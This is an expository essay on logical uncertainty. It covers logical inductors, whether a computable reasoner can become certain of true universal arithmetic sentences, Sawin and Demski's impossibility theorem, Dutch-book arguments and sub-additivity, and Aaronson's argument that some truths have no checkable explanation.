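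The problem with the guess is worse than this reply suggests. PA also proves each instance of a true Π2 sentence, so the guess requires certainty of every true Π2 sentence, including the sentence G from Sawin and Demski's theorem. But the probability of G comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, so no computable predictor that respects consequences and negations can satisfy the guess.

If we restrict φ to properties that a program can check, the guess requires certainty only of true Π1 sentences. The labelling predictor meets this requirement, but it keeps changing its predictions about some other sentences forever.

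### Can any method learn a universal claim from its instances?

In another discussion, someone asked whether a logical inductor's probability for "for all n, φ(n)" tends to 1 as it learns φ(0), ..., φ(N) for larger and larger N. The example was the Collatz conjecture, according to which every positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and replace it with three times itself plus 1 when it is odd. Computers have confirmed this for starting numbers up to 2^68. One answer was that logical inductors do not have this convergence property and that no alternative can have it.

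The answer is right about logical inductors, as the case of Con(PA) shows.

The claim about alternatives is wrong without further conditions, as the answer's author later recognised. The original argument showed that no procedure can correctly sort all arithmetical sentences into true and false. A method whose values only have to tend to 1 can do more than such a sorting procedure could. The correction describes a search for counterexamples, like the instance-checking predictor's, that succeeds for every true Π1 sentence.

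The method extends even to Π2 sentences. Let the value of "for every x there is a y with R(x,y)" be 1 − 1/(k + 2) once a program has found a suitable y for each of the first k values of x. If the sentence is true, its value tends to 1. If it is false and x = 98 is the first value with no suitable y, k stops increasing at 98 and the value stays at 0.99. The correction acknowledges that such methods give some false sentences values close to 1. In a coherent assignment, the true negation of this sentence would have probability 0.01.

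Mathematical proofs settle this disagreement. Some methods become certain of every true universal sentence, but none of them also converges to a coherent limit.

### The objection from non-standard models

One argument against certainty is that no finite number of successful checks can rule out a non-standard model in which the universal sentence is false. In the discussion about logical inductors, someone asked why some traders could not consider only standard numbers.

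They cannot, because no formula is true of exactly the standard numbers in a non-standard model. Such a formula would be true of 0, and whenever it was true of a number, it would also be true of the next. By PA's principle of induction, it would then be true of every element, including the non-standard ones.

This shows that the checks and PA together do not imply the universal sentence, but ordinary induction does not require them to. Ten thousand white swans are evidence that all swans are white, even though they do not imply it. The argument from non-standard models shows that a reasoner may doubt the universal sentence, but not that it should keep doubting forever.

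A defender of certainty can also say that "every number" means every standard number. Mercier and colleagues describe an instrumental reason for restricting the models this way: inductive logic may only need to help us reason about the countably many things we will encounter. Those things do not include a non-standard proof of 0 = 1.

One side holds that beliefs should match the truth about the standard numbers, so doubt about Con(PA) is an error that more checking should reduce. The other holds that beliefs should reflect what follows from the axioms, which leave Con(PA) open, so the doubt is correct. No theorem decides between these aims, but Sawin and Demski proved that a computable reasoner meeting certain coherence conditions can achieve the first for all true universal sentences only by disbelieving some true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that...".

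### What betting arguments can justify

The usual betting argument for the laws of probability assumes that someone eventually settles every bet. Demski pointed out that this is unrealistic in mathematics, where a conjecture may remain open forever. He examined what the argument still supports if a ticket on a sentence pays $1 only when someone verifies it.

Suppose φ and ψ are incompatible, and a reasoner prices them at 40 cents each and "φ or ψ" at 60 cents. A bookmaker can sell the reasoner the first two tickets and buy the third, for an immediate profit of 20 cents. The bookmaker keeps at least this profit in every case. If someone verifies φ itself or ψ itself, the later payments cancel, and if someone verifies only "φ or ψ", the reasoner owes the bookmaker another dollar.

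Now suppose the prices are 30 cents each for φ and ψ and 90 cents for "φ or ψ". The bookmaker makes the opposite trades and starts with a profit of 30 cents. But if someone proves "φ or ψ" and nobody ever verifies either part, the bookmaker has to pay a dollar and loses 70 cents overall. So the betting argument only establishes that

P(φ) + P(ψ) ≤ P(φ or ψ).

Demski calls this rule sub-additivity. It allows an undecided sentence and its negation to have probability 0.3 each, although "φ or not φ" has probability 1. Another option is the philosopher Brian Weatherson's intuitionistic probability, which keeps additivity but uses a logic in which "φ or not φ" is not always a theorem. Coherent assignments satisfy both sets of rules, so Demski argues only that bets may give us no reason to require coherence, not that coherence is wrong.

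Sawin and Demski's theorem still applies under sub-additivity, because its proof requires only that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to at most 1, which sub-additivity guarantees.

Betting arguments give even less support to requiring certainty. If a Π1 sentence is false, a counterexample eventually settles every bet on it, so a reasoner who keeps giving it a high probability loses money. If it is true but unprovable, nobody can ever collect on a bet about it. A reasoner can price a $1 bet on Con(PA) at 70 cents forever, and an opponent who buys it at that price never gets paid. Only a proof or refutation could settle a bet on a Π2 sentence, because no finite set of checks can.

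Logical inductors do not depend on bets being settled, because the criterion values a trader's shares in every plausible world. This ensures a coherent limit even for sentences that PA never decides, but it also allows permanent doubt. A trader who buys a share of Con(PA) at 70 cents every day is down $70 after 100 days in any world where Con(PA) is false. Some of these worlds remain plausible forever, so the trader's possible losses have no bound and the purchases do not count as exploitation. Whether a reasoner should care about a share's value in a world that PA merely fails to exclude is again a question about rationality.

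### Restricting probabilities to questions with a checking procedure

Some participants in these discussions want to avoid the problem by assigning probabilities only to sentences that we know how to settle given enough time. One commenter distinguished uncertainty about the first digit of an enormous number, which a known calculation would remove, from uncertainty about the twin prime conjecture, which we have no such procedure to settle, and argued that only the first kind matters in practice. For example, someone trying to read an encrypted message has a slow method of decoding it and lacks only the computing time. Even "is this cipher breakable?" becomes a finite question if we ask whether a program below a given size can break messages of a given length.

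A logical inductor could follow this proposal by opening the market in a sentence only after the deductive process has proved that some procedure settles it. True Π1 sentences that PA does not decide would then never receive a price. The commenter also hoped for useful bounds on how long learning takes, which logical inductors cannot provide in general. For sentences that a procedure provably settles, we can easily compute some bound by running the procedure and seeing when it ends, but this doesn't help if we want a good estimate before then.

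Another participant objected that general theorems help us answer particular questions faster. A program that counts the arrangements of 100 objects one by one would never finish in practice. Someone who knows that n objects have n! arrangements can instead calculate 100! and find that it has 158 digits and begins with a 9. A reasoner that ignored general statements would do worse than one that used them.

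The first commenter partly answered the objection by replying that we can settle the formula for any particular n by counting, so the proposal still covers each instance. By provability induction, a logical inductor can come to trust a pattern of theorems early without being certain of the universal sentence. The reasoner still needs some way of finding useful patterns, but the objector conceded that this might not involve assigning probabilities to general statements. So the example shows that general statements are useful, but not that a reasoner must become certain of the true ones.

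### Whether limits matter

So far, both sides have asked what a reasoner should believe after unlimited calculation. Mercier and colleagues doubt that this matters for finite beings. At any stage, someone using a limit-computable probability does not know how far the current value is from the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. They think John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead dismisses long-run guarantees too quickly, but they want a known rate of convergence.

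*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* likewise calls convergence to a good limit a fairly weak constraint on beliefs at finite times. If 25 per cent of the questions in some class have had the answer "yes", a quick estimate for a new one should be close to 0.25. The limit does not show whether a reasoner makes such estimates, because the probability for each decidable question ends up at 0 or 1. The paper's algorithm gives up coherence in the limit to get these estimates right, and the paper lists this as the algorithm's main drawback. Logical inductors later achieved both good estimates and a coherent limit.

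These objections weaken positive results about limits more than negative ones. A proof that a method eventually succeeds may be of little use to someone with a deadline. But if no method can meet a demand even with unlimited time, none can meet it by a deadline. For example, no convergent predictor with a coherent limit can come within 1 per cent of certainty on every true Π1 sentence by a stage we can calculate in advance, because it cannot do so by any stage.

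Sawin and Demski's theorem also implies that, at finite stages, a predictor that satisfies the four assumptions keeps becoming nearly certain of the false sentence "not G". Faster computers or a better algorithm cannot prevent this.

The theorem puts no bound on when the errors occur, however. We could make a predictor give every sentence probability 1/2 for its first 10^100 stages without violating any of the assumptions, so the first serious error might come long after anyone had stopped using it. A predictor can also be right about any particular finite list of sentences, since its program could have the answers built in. Someone who cares only about a finite list and a fixed deadline can therefore ignore these limits, but also has no reason to demand eventual certainty of every true Π1 sentence.

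### Explanations that a computer can check

Mathematicians often have convincing reasons to believe a conjecture that no one has proved. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the twin prime and Collatz conjectures as examples in *Explanation-Gödel and Plausibility-Gödel*. He thinks, on statistical grounds, that either could be false only through an absurd coincidence. One might hope that every true sentence has a convincing explanation of this kind, even if it has no proof.

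Aaronson shows that some true sentences have no acceptable explanation if a computer can check explanations and only true sentences have acceptable ones. Let E be a program that accepts or rejects proposed explanations, and let S be a sentence equivalent to "E accepts no explanation of S". If S were false, E would accept an explanation of a false sentence, which contradicts the second condition. So S is true, and E accepts no explanation of it. In a comment on the post, Danylo Yakymenko gave a proof without self-reference. A program could list all sentences with accepted explanations, but no program can list exactly the true sentences.

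S is a Π1 sentence, because a program can test each possible explanation in turn. Aaronson's argument therefore already applies at the first level, where the instance-checking predictor succeeds. Unlike E, whose acceptance is final, the predictor can lower a high probability when it finds a counterexample. It approaches certainty of S as it checks more possible explanations, but it never confirms S.

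Paul Christiano suggested a weaker standard, under which a program accepts arguments that merely make a sentence plausible, so it may sometimes accept an argument for a false sentence. We can again construct a sentence that is true exactly when the program accepts no argument for it. This sentence may now be false, in which case the program accepts an argument for it, and the existence of that argument refutes it. Aaronson finds this strange but not fatal, since many false statements have had good arguments in their favour.

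The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in a comment, went further and said we should expect heuristic arguments to support some false statements. Joshua Zelinsky gave the example of x³ + y³ = z³, which has no solutions in positive whole numbers, although a standard way of estimating the number of solutions suggests there are infinitely many. There are about N³ ways to choose three numbers up to N, and each choice has roughly a 1/N³ chance of satisfying the equation, so the expected number of solutions grows by about the same amount each time N doubles.

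Zelinsky also noted that a program could cover every truth by accepting every argument, so a useful standard of plausibility needs further conditions. The assumptions about consequences and negations are such conditions. Christiano's sentence could be true or false, depending on the program, whereas the four assumptions together imply that G is true.
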